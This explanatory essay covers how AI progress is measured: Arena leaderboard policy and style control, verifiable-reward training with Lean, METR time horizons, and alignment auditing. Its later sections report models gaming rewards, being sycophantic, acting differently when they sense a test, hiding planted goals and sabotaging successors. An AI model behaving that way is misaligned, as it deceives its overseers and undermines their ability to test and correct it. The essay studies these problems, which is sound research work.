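LMArena revised its rules within weeks. Under its *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025, if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, the released model's score would be labeled "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. LMArena also promised to publish a list of retired models and all the votes behind the leaderboard. In September it extended the label, now worded "preliminary", to every model that had been tested anonymously, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

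Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the rules in force in October 2026, which also address the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a score on the site before its model's full public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the score.

But Arena did not adopt the two strictest proposals from Singh and colleagues: publishing every variant's score and limiting each developer to about three variants at a time. Developers can still test several variants and receive the results privately. Arena also gives them conversations from these tests to help improve their models, while it now promises the public only "a fraction of the data," less than it promised before.

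### Length, formatting and tone

Voters respond to how an answer looks as well as what it contains. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to separate the two with a method called style control. They measured each answer's length and counted its headings, lists and bold passages. The difference in length between two answers is

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

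Dividing by the total makes 20 extra words count for more in a short answer than in a long one. They then added z to the Bradley-Terry model. In simplified form, A's chance of winning becomes

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + cz)),

where a and b are the models' strengths on a logarithmic scale and c shows how much voters favour length. The program estimates all three from the votes, and Arena ranks the models by strength alone. Suppose that c is 0.5 and that A's answers have 600 words to B's 200. Then z is 0.5, and A would win 56 percent of the time even if the two models were equally strong. Style control removes that advantage from A's rating.

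Length mattered much more than the other features. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added adjustments for emojis and tone. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64 percent of the time, and the experimental Llama 4 dropped in rank once Arena adjusted for these features.

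Style control can overcorrect. A model that works through a problem step by step may write a longer and better answer, and style control may attribute part of the improvement to length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say that randomised trials would be needed to settle it. Style also has some value in itself. A textbook chapter published by Manning argues that training on human preferences would still benefit users even if it only made chatbots more fun.

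It can also remove too little, because it covers only the features someone thought to measure. The program that classifies tone is instructed to ignore the user's messages, so it cannot detect when a friendly answer is agreeing with a mistake. In May 2026 Arena found two more biases in one group of votes and began to correct for both. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model that had answered earlier in the conversation.

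Factual errors are harder to adjust for because voters may not notice them. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Rating accuracy separately from other qualities considerably improved AI judges' evaluations but did not significantly improve those of crowd workers. In July 2026 Arena introduced a leaderboard that adjusts ratings for factual accuracy.

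### How well Arena agrees with other measures

Arena runs a second leaderboard for agents, AI systems that carry out whole jobs with tools such as a web browser or a command line. It ranks the same models quite differently, as 杨 (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* for the Chinese site DoNews.

| Model | Rank for text answers | Rank for agent work |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 4 |
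| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7 | 1 |

The text ratings may also hide progress. Fable 5.2 has 1503 points, the same as the current rating of Claude Opus 4.6, which Arena first listed in February 2026. Yet the earlier Fable 5 did far better than Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, even allowing for that benchmark's faults. Fable 5.2 and Opus 4.6 may both answer everyday questions so well that voters choose between them on style. Or Anthropic may have concentrated on programming and agent work, and its models' conversation did not improve.

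AI judges are a cheaper substitute for voters, but their preferences may be a worse guide to capability. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) compared AI judges' preferences with results on concrete tests of safety, world knowledge and instruction following. It found no correlation with any of the three, and the judges put style ahead of factual accuracy. Researchers at Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own answers 70 percent more often than people do.

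### Open-ended work in late 2026

Testers have responded partly by collecting votes on more specialised work. *DSArena* (2026) describes a site where people compare complete data analysis reports and give reasons for their votes, which the researchers examine alongside objective features of each report. Scale AI started a rival general leaderboard in 2025 that adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025). Artificial Analysis publishes ratings on GDPval, a set of tasks from professional jobs. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked third of 339 entries by these ratings in a spring 2026 list by Doroshenko.

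Arena has moved away from paired votes for agent work. Since June 2026 it has randomly assigned models to users' jobs and recorded signals such as whether the user marks the job a success, whether they praise or complain, and whether the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist.

These signals can also mislead. One of the first signals measured how often a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. Arena found that this had hidden an advantage of the newest models, which need fewer corrections, and changed the formula in September.

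Preference ratings still play a part in launches. Arena added Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra to its text leaderboard in early September 2026, within days of their release, and its rules let developers get a preliminary score on launch day. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, since July it has also published scores from reward models trained on its votes, so that a new model can have a rating before many people have voted. These scores are a proxy for votes, which are a proxy for usefulness. But companies now also promote coding and agent scores, as they did with DeepSWE that month, so a high place on Arena is only one of several results they compete for.

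### Why better chatbots did not satisfy more voters

Voters' standards can also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It used only votes on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed, so any change in the verdicts had to come from the voters, their requests or the site.

The share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs of models that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent. But in 2024, when most votes were cast, the stronger model in each pair kept winning the same share of votes that picked a winner. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than newcomers in 2023 had been. The rise persisted after the researchers adjusted for the language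 and difficulty of the requests, though they did not have the text of the requests and could identify voters only by network address.

The models on the site improved greatly over the same period. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from August 2024 would score 78 percent against one from May 2023, a lead of about 220 points. Yet voters across the whole site called both answers bad 19.4 percent of the time in May 2023 and 20.6 percent in August 2024. A company that tracked only user satisfaction would have seen no progress.

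This is evidence that a field can seem to progress slowly when it is improving, since chatbots could appear to stand still while voters' own comparisons showed rapid improvement. It is weaker evidence that a field can improve quickly without a robust measure of success. The models did improve quickly although conversation has no answer key, but developers may also have made them better at conversation by training them on tasks that do have one.

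Comparing new models with unchanged old ones avoids the problem of rising standards, because a voter only judges which answer is better. But this requires Arena to keep showing some old models. Singh and colleagues found that it had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models they studied. As a result, it compares most new models with old ones only indirectly, through a chain of models that competed in between.

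## Mathematics and research ideas: progress with and without an automatic check

Unlike conversation, many problems in mathematics have an answer key, so developers can train a model on them with an automatic check. It usually takes a person to judge whether a research idea is any good. The same models do both kinds of work, in the same years and with the same computing power, so comparing the two tests the argument about slow fields more directly than comparing HIV with Alzheimer's, or proteins with RNA. If the argument is right, models should improve much faster at proving theorems than at choosing research questions.

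### How an automatic check trains a model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards starts with a language model that can already write passable answers and a large set of problems that a program can mark. In a common version, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and the program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training software then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. It adjusts the model to make answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

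Suppose that two of eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The model becomes more likely to do whatever it did in the two successful attempts, without anyone having to show it how to solve the problem. The software repeats this over many thousands of problems.

If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, the model learns nothing because they all get the same score. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has less than a 1 percent chance of producing a right answer in a group of eight. So developers need both an automatic check and problems the model can sometimes solve, or else a way to reward partial solutions.

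Comparing a model's final number with an answer key works for school problems but has limits in research, because the model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning and many theorems have no number to compare.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language and proof checker that Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft Research in 2013. A mathematician writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, and a small core program called the kernel checks that every step follows from axioms, definitions or earlier results.

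For example, most people would accept without proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, but Lean requires the details. If a and b are even, there are whole numbers r and s such that a = r + r and b = s + s. Then a + b = (r + s) + (r + s), which is a whole number added to itself, so a + b is even. If a step is missing or wrong, Lean rejects the whole proof, however convincing it looks to a human reader.

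Proving theorems in Lean meets most of the conditions Jason Wei gave for tasks that are easy to train on. Everyone agrees on what counts as a proof, computers can check many proofs at once and usually quickly, and a correct proof passes every time. In the two-field model, the measurement error would be close to zero. However, Lean does not rank proofs, so a clumsy one earns the same reward as an elegant one.

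Developers still have to close some loopholes. Lean lets users mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry" or declare a new axiom, which is useful while a proof is in progress. A model could use either one to earn rewards without proving anything, so the program that gives out the rewards has to reject any proof that contains "sorry" or a new axiom.

### Mathematics in 2026

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could solve hardly any problems from a high school competition in 2024. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Around October 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics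 Institute had offered a million dollars for each of these problems.

In November OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and Lean checked the proof. The conjecture held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Sophie Huiberts (2026) calls the conjecture one of the two big open problems in optimisation.

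Automatic checking has also helped with old proofs. Mathematicians needed about 15,000 pages to classify the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, wrote a computer-checked version of the proof in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

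These results fit the argument about slow fields, but a clear standard of success cannot fully explain them. Mathematicians have judged one another's proofs for more than 2,000 years without solving problems at this pace. As with protein structures, the breakthrough also required new methods, much more computing power and a large archive of earlier work. Automatic checks let developers use the old standard to train models.

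### What a proof checker cannot judge

Lean checks a proof of the statement someone typed, which may differ from the one they meant. In Lean's natural numbers, which start at zero, subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives zero. The claim that (a − b) + b always equals a therefore looks true but fails when a = 2 and b = 3, because 2 − 3 is 0 and adding 3 gives 3.

A mistake in stating a hard theorem can also make it trivial to prove. If the theorem's conditions contradict each other, for instance by requiring a number to be both above 3 and below 2, anything follows from them and Lean will accept a very short proof. A model searching for rewards is likely to find such mistakes, because an accidentally easy statement is easier to prove than the intended one. A person still has to read the final statement and its definitions, though for a proof as long as the classification, this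 is far less work than reading the whole argument.

A checker also cannot measure whether a theorem was worth proving. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI systems can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry." Patel agrees that progress has been concentrated in the parts of mathematics that are easiest to verify, such as finding counterexamples. The disproof of the Hirsch conjecture is one such counterexample.

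The value of a new concept may take a long time to become clear. In an interview with Patel, the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson discussed conceptual breakthroughs that take as long as a century to verify. Bernhard Riemann set out a geometry of curved spaces in 1854, and Albert Einstein built general relativity on it in 1915. A proof checker could have confirmed Riemann's theorems immediately, but no program could have scored them on their later use in physics.

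### Why research judgment might improve more slowly

Many AI researchers think that models are still poor at hard-to-verify work, such as choosing a research question, and some expect this to continue. They point to the lack of good feedback, since even expert reviewers often cannot tell how important an idea will be, and finding out may take years. Developers could get quick verdicts from another AI model or a crowd of voters, but a model trained heavily on those verdicts may learn to score well without producing better ideas.

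Epoch AI found that AI progress accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that the acceleration may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine learning problems without external tools. A program also scores WeirdML, so the difficulty of checking cannot explain this exception. Epoch suggests that developers had not focused their training on this kind of test, and notes that the data cover only about a year before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

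Most people judge whether models are getting better at research ideas from their own use of them. A researcher asks a model to propose an experiment, reads the proposal and rejects it. If the next model's proposal is better but still unusable, the researcher rejects that too. After several generations, the models may seem not to have improved.

### Fourteen requirements for one experiment

An experiment in 2026 showed how this can happen. A researcher gave 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, three attempts each to reproduce part of a 2018 paper on debate between AI systems. The task needed both working code and an understanding of the idea behind it.

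In the original experiment, the judge is a small neural network that has to recognise a handwritten digit from only six pixels of the image. Two debaters take turns revealing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, and the judge picks the winner. The debaters choose their pixels by tree search, a method from game-playing programs that looks ahead through possible moves.

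The researcher wrote down 14 requirements for a correct version and counted how many each attempt met.

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Soon lost its way while writing the digit classifier |
| GPT-3.5 | Defined the classifier correctly, but made other mistakes, such as choosing pixels at random |
| GPT-4 | Got neither the judge nor the debate right |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Left placeholders where the hardest code should have been |
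| GPT-4o | Left placeholders or got the tree search wrong |
| o1 | Built a real tree search and debate in one of three attempts |
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | Came close, with subtle errors |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 | Mostly reproduced the experiment, with GPT-5.6 succeeding all three times |

One of the subtle errors was a missing minus sign, which made the lying debater choose pixels that helped its opponent instead of hurting it.

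Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed on a pass-or-fail measure, so the ability seemed to appear suddenly. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, about three years before GPT-5.

A short calculation shows why the two measures differ so much. If a model meets each of the 14 requirements independently with probability p, it meets all of them with probability p¹⁴.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average number met | Chance of meeting all 14 |
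|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.0 | 0.006% |
| 70% | 9.8 | 0.7% |
| 80% | 11.2 | 4.4% |
| 90% | 12.6 | 23% |
| 95% | 13.3 | 49% |
| 99% | 13.9 | 87% |

The improvement from 50 to 80 percent is much larger than the one from 90 to 99, but someone who counts only complete successes would hardly notice it because it occurs at the bottom of the scale.

Rewarding only complete success affects training too. A model that meets each requirement 70 percent of the time would produce a complete success in only about one in 19 groups of eight attempts, and it would learn nothing from the other groups. If the reward were the number of requirements met, nearly every group would contain better and worse attempts for it to learn from. In 2023, the attempts were so poor that the task itself might have seemed impossible to verify. The researcher concluded that some tasks may look unverifiable today partly because models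 are still bad at them.

This was a single task, and the researcher picked it knowing that models could now do it. A task on which models had improved for three years and then stopped would have led to a different conclusion. The task was also to reproduce published work, so there was a right answer on which to base the 14 requirements. Nobody can write such a list for a research idea that no one has had yet. The experiment shows that an unchanging verdict can hide steady progress, but finding out whether this happens with research ideas would require partial scores for them.

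### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers had a similar argument in 2023. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) had described abilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had, often with a sharp jump between them. These jumps suggested that nobody could predict what the next model could do.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that many of the jumps came from the scoring. On arithmetic, for example, a model usually got credit only if every digit of its answer was right. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one of which was exact match.

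Partial scores rise more smoothly than counts of complete successes, but they are not always better. A user may care only about complete success, because a proof with one false step is invalid and a debate with a missing minus sign tests the wrong thing. Partial scores are more useful for forecasting, because they can rise for years before the complete successes begin. However, researchers find it easier to choose a suitable partial score afterwards, when they know which parts of the task mattered.

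### Whether progress slows can depend on the scale

Partial credit changes the shape of a progress curve, and so do other choices of scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has a unit like the degree Celsius, which stands for the same change in temperature anywhere on the scale. Benchmark scores can usually show which of two models is better. But a five-point gain may be a small improvement at one part of the scale and a large one at another, so the scores cannot show whether progress is slowing or speeding up.

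METR tried to provide a more meaningful unit in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and fitted a curve relating each model's success to the human time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. In simplified form, a model with horizon h succeeds on a task that takes a person time t with probability

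1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50 percent whatever k is.

The curve can describe the same progress in several ways. For example, three hypothetical models might have horizons of 1, 4 and 16 hours, with k equal to 1.

| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |
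| One-hour tasks solved | 50% | 80% | 94% |
| Odds of solving a one-hour task | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 |

The same models can seem to improve at a slowing, steady or accelerating rate, depending on the measure. The share of tasks solved rises by 30 points and then by 14, so progress seems to have slowed by about half. The odds of success quadruple both times, which suggests steady progress. Measured in hours, the gain grows from 3 to 12, which looks like acceleration.

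Human working time is a more natural unit than benchmark points, but equal proportional increases in it may still not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

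The human times are also uncertain, because METR had only a few successful attempts for some tasks and none for others. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a consistent error in these times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Their doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would affect the doubling time, and the published data are not enough to tell whether it did.

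By August 2026 the original tasks were nearly too easy to measure the models' abilities, and METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. METR added longer tasks that autumn. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers.

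### Does cheap checking explain what models do well?

If automatic checks drive progress, models should do best on tasks where they can easily check their own work. In 2026, a researcher looked for this pattern in METR's data by having GPT-5.4 explore each task and record which of about 25 features it had, such as a quick way to find out one's exact score or a solution that combined only known methods. The researcher then compared these features with how much better or worse four leading models had done on each task than expected from its length.

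Almost none of the features were clearly related to success. The three that the researcher had thought most promising, each combining several simpler ones, had small effects, and one effect was the opposite of what the researcher expected. Having a solution that was easy to check did not clearly predict success. Among the other features, only having a solution made entirely of known methods was related to success, and only barely, on one of three statistical measures.

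This is weak evidence against the argument about slow fields. METR chose tasks with clear success criteria that a program could apply, so the comparison left out tasks that only people can judge. GPT-5.4 may also have labelled the tasks poorly. The researcher still thinks models are much stronger on some kinds of work than others, and suspects this depends partly on how similar the work is to the training data and whether a model can improve its solution in small steps.

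The 2025 paper on time horizons found a clearer difference. Models did much worse on "messier" tasks, which were closer to ordinary work because, for example, they had unclear goals or changing conditions. But performance on these tasks rose at a similar rate. So a model can be much worse at one kind of task than another without improving more slowly at it. People who argue about slow fields often miss this distinction.

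### Research work that people have to judge

For its November 2026 update, METR also gave models tasks with no automatic check. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers to assess. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

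Those results seem to show no progress, but METR also used a graded scale. A year earlier, it had rated the models' test designs "clearly below the bar", while it rates those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A researcher who asked only whether a design was useful would have given the same answer both times. METR's Matt Putz still expects trends on such tasks to be hard to establish, because each judgment takes expert time and experts may disagree.

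The philosophical arguments come from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA). Experts score more than a thousand arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety, and models are graded on how well they match those scores. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, reports rapid, steady gains on LMCA over three years and calculates that models will match the experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend continues. However, agreement with experts is a proxy for good judgment, and a poor guide to ideas that the experts would fail to recognise.

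Models seem to have particular trouble deciding what to aim for. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's evaluations. But on an open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. Researchers often have to make that choice themselves, whereas a benchmark problem comes with the measure already chosen.

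Tests inside companies suggest a larger gap. When OpenAI employees delegate research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the company's agents complete 46 percent of them, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). With k at 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon should complete about 90 percent of three-hour tasks. A 46 percent success rate implies a horizon of only about two and a half hours.

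Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a related comparison at the stricter standard of 80 percent success. Task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. This slower growth is better evidence of slow progress than a low score alone. But employees may delegate harder or vaguer tasks as the models improve, just as speech researchers moved on to harder recordings, and that would hide some of the gain.

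By contrast, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose quickly, even though people judge the work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real projects that freelancers had been paid to do, in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People judged whether each agent's work was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 percent in November 2026, while two other leading models scored about 21 percent.

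That is very fast progress on work that people judge. The judges have a fixed standard because the professional's version of each project stays the same, whereas Arena voters became harder to satisfy. Part of the rise may come from agents that improved only slightly, from nearly good enough to just good enough, and so went from failure to success. In that case, the 2.5 percent score understated how good the 2025 agents were, and the later jump exaggerates the gain. Freelance projects also come with a client's instructions, so the agents did not have to decide what was worth making.

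Todd gives several other examples of rapid progress. On a set of legal tasks from the company Harvey, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16 percent in November. Another benchmark measures "research taste" by how little computing power a model's experiments need to reach a given result, and progress on it sped up around the start of 2026. Todd also points to rising spending on legal AI and to sales of partly AI-written books, but these are better evidence of adoption than of quality.

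Todd's benchmarks have the same weakness as Wei's evidence for the verifier's law, because they leave out any skill that nobody has managed to score. The research taste benchmark even has a numerical result that a program could use as a reward. The benchmarks still support Todd's view that verifiability is a matter of degree.

### Whether gains in mathematics carry over

Patel used to think that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November 2026, Patel announced a change of mind, and now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was the speed of progress in mathematics.

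Patel accepts Ord's point about mathematics but thinks it matters less for AI research. Mathematicians prove theorems partly to understand the ideas behind them, so a long list of solved problems is worth less to them than a new concept. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model more capable, and it can find out by experiment. A system that persistently combines known ideas could therefore be very valuable even if it never had a profound idea. Patel's example is the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that people could have invented it two years earlier from ideas already available.

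Some evidence for this comes from inside the companies. Patel cites METR, which concluded after three months at Anthropic that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. The restriction to well-scoped tasks is important because someone has to define the scope of each task.

AI research is also harder to check than mathematics. Lean checks a proof the same way however famous the theorem is, but a change that improves a small model may not help a large one. Researchers usually test ideas on small models because a full-scale training run can take months and cost a lot, so most of their experiments measure only a proxy for full-scale performance. An AI system that optimised hard for results on small models could find many improvements that disappear at full size. How well small experiments predict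 large ones probably matters more to Patel's forecast than how many conjectures AI has settled.

Another possibility is that skills learned on checkable problems transfer to problems that are harder to check. Planning, looking for errors and trying another approach are useful in most kinds of work. Todd expects this transfer and estimates that hard-to-verify skills are only a couple of years behind easily checked ones. The Remote Labor Index fits that view, but the figures from OpenAI suggest that much of the skill doesn't transfer.

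In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel concedes some of the objections and repeats an older complaint that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. An employee who receives vague criticism for six months usually gets better at the job without an answer key. A model that cannot learn this way depends more on tasks its developers could score in advance.

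Forecasters who have seen the same results still disagree. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo estimated the chance that, before 2029, AI research would speed itself up enough to produce systems better than any human expert. Erdil said around 20 percent and Kokotajlo said more than 50. Erdil gives a median date of 2040 for full automation but expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store, where games usually show players whether they have won.

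## AI alignment research: a field without an agreed measure of progress

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, even in situations nobody has tested. Researchers worry most about future systems that could form aims of their own and deceive people to pursue them. No program can confirm that a model will keep behaving well in the way that Lean, a proof checker, can confirm a mathematical proof.

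*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* contrasts alignment research with car safety. Engineers crash-test cars to get a good idea of what would happen in a real crash. A fault they miss usually leads to a few accidents and a recall. An AI system that behaves well while people can correct it might behave differently once it has the power to resist them, and nobody can safely test this by giving it that power.

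A model may also behave well because it suspects it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0 percent of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but that the rate rose to about 8 percent after researchers partly suppressed its awareness of being tested.

### Counting failures that almost never happen

Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in a million tasks. A developer that runs 100,000 realistic tests has a 90 percent chance of seeing no failures. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure. If the model handled 100 million tasks a day, it would fail about 100 times a day.

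Comparing two training methods takes even more tests. If one method halves the failure rate to one in two million, researchers need about 47 million tests of each model for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Failures this rare therefore rule out the quick comparisons that speech researchers made under the common task method. Developers can make failures more frequent by testing only difficult situations, but the result then depends on which situations they thought of.

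The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, hopes to estimate a model's failure rate without waiting for failures to appear. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to calculate the estimate from the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Developers would then train the model to reduce the estimate. Because the estimate is a proxy, Winer says it has to stay accurate even when this training could make it misleading.

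ARC's researchers have a clear test of progress toward their intermediate goal, which is whether an estimate beats running the network on random inputs. Their estimates have passed this test for the average output of simple networks with random weights. But a chatbot has learned weights and receives requests from real people. Winer's list of missing pieces includes a way to handle such inputs and a mathematical definition of the behaviour developers should reward.

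### The case for a single number

Marks (2025) argues in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* that the lack of a score to improve holds alignment researchers back. Architecture designers, by contrast, try to lower perplexity, a model's uncertainty about the next word. Efficiency engineers try to process more text per second, and designers of reinforcement learning algorithms try to earn more reward in standard environments. Marks concedes that people could game these numbers but says that in practice they rarely do, so improving the numbers is nearly the same as making progress.

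Alignment researchers find it hard to say what would count as progress. They study reward hacking, where a model satisfies a scoring rule without doing the intended task, and sycophancy, where it tells users what they want to hear. But many treat these problems as test cases for a general solution to alignment. If a method stopped reward hacking and left sycophancy unchanged, researchers might disagree about whether it was progress on alignment.

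Marks describes four problems caused by the lack of an agreed measure. New researchers don't know what to work on, so the field is hard to expand. Nobody can tell which approaches deserve more investment, so people argue about it. A few senior figures end up setting the direction, although they have limited time, disagree with one another and may be wrong. Researchers often learn whether a project went well only from how others receive the finished paper.

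These costs are plausible, and two of them amount to selection error and the lack of a signal for improvement. But Marks supports them with experience rather than data. The fields in the comparison also have simpler goals, so they might have progressed faster even with worse measures.

### Hunting for planted flaws

The proposed number comes from alignment auditing, which means investigating a model for worrying goals or behaviour. Researchers train a model to have a known flaw. An AI agent that hasn't been told the flaw then investigates the model, and its score is the share of attempts in which it finds the flaw. To test a new tool, researchers give it to the agent and see whether the score rises.

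This would change how researchers judge their methods. Model diffing, for example, looks for differences between two versions of a model. Its developers might currently apply it to a few models and ask whether the results look right. Marks would instead have them test whether it helps an agent discover, say, that training a model on insecure code has made it misbehave much more widely.

Another method, fuzzing, adds random noise to a model's internal activity to see whether it reveals something it would normally withhold. Researchers have built separate evaluations for fuzzing and similar methods, which makes the methods hard to compare. Recommender researchers had the same problem. A standard set of flawed models would make comparison easier, as a shared test would.

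In 2025, Marks knew of only one high-quality test model for open-ended audits, which Anthropic had trained to do whatever reward models rate highly and to keep this secret. Its training data included documents that largely revealed the secret, so an auditing agent that found one had most of the answer. Anthropic's researchers also had to develop and test their agents on this same model.

More attempts on the same model would not solve this. Suppose an agent's success rate averages 50 percent across all the flawed models that matter, with a standard deviation of 15 points between models. An estimate of that average from a hundred attempts on one model would have a typical error of about 16 points. Spreading the same hundred attempts across ten models, ten on each, would reduce the error to about 7 points.

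Marks is also concerned that tools might work only on planted flaws. One remedy is to test agents on released models with known problems, such as a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it was sycophantic. This would be more realistic, but researchers could check agents' findings only against problems that people had already found. When researchers plant a flaw, they know it is there and can tell whether an agent missed it.

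The people who set up an agent can also accidentally give away the answer. Someone who knows that a model sabotages the training of its successor may write instructions that steer the agent towards looking for sabotage. Such a hint matters because most of the work in an audit is thinking of the right hypothesis, and testing it is comparatively easy. The test models will also need to change as AI does. Marks therefore claims only that agents' success rate "has the right shape to be a progress metric."

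Anthropic has since used this kind of score. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training rewarded accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true. So the team also had auditing agents use the tool to investigate a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than those using other methods, and could succeed even without access to the misaligned model's training data.

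The auditing score was useful here because it differed from the measure used in training. But Marks was a member of the team, and one project at one company does not show that the wider field has adopted that score.

### Can a number recognise a new idea?

Richard, a commenter on Marks's post, called "numbers-go-up science" an oxymoron. Richard drew on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who distinguished ordinary research from scientific revolutions that replace a field's basic concepts. On this view, great science produces concepts that nobody can compare numerically with the old ones. Richard added that alignment is a serious problem precisely because machine learning researchers pursued better numbers instead of a deep understanding of what they were building. If alignment researchers did the same, they would neglect what they most need to contribute.

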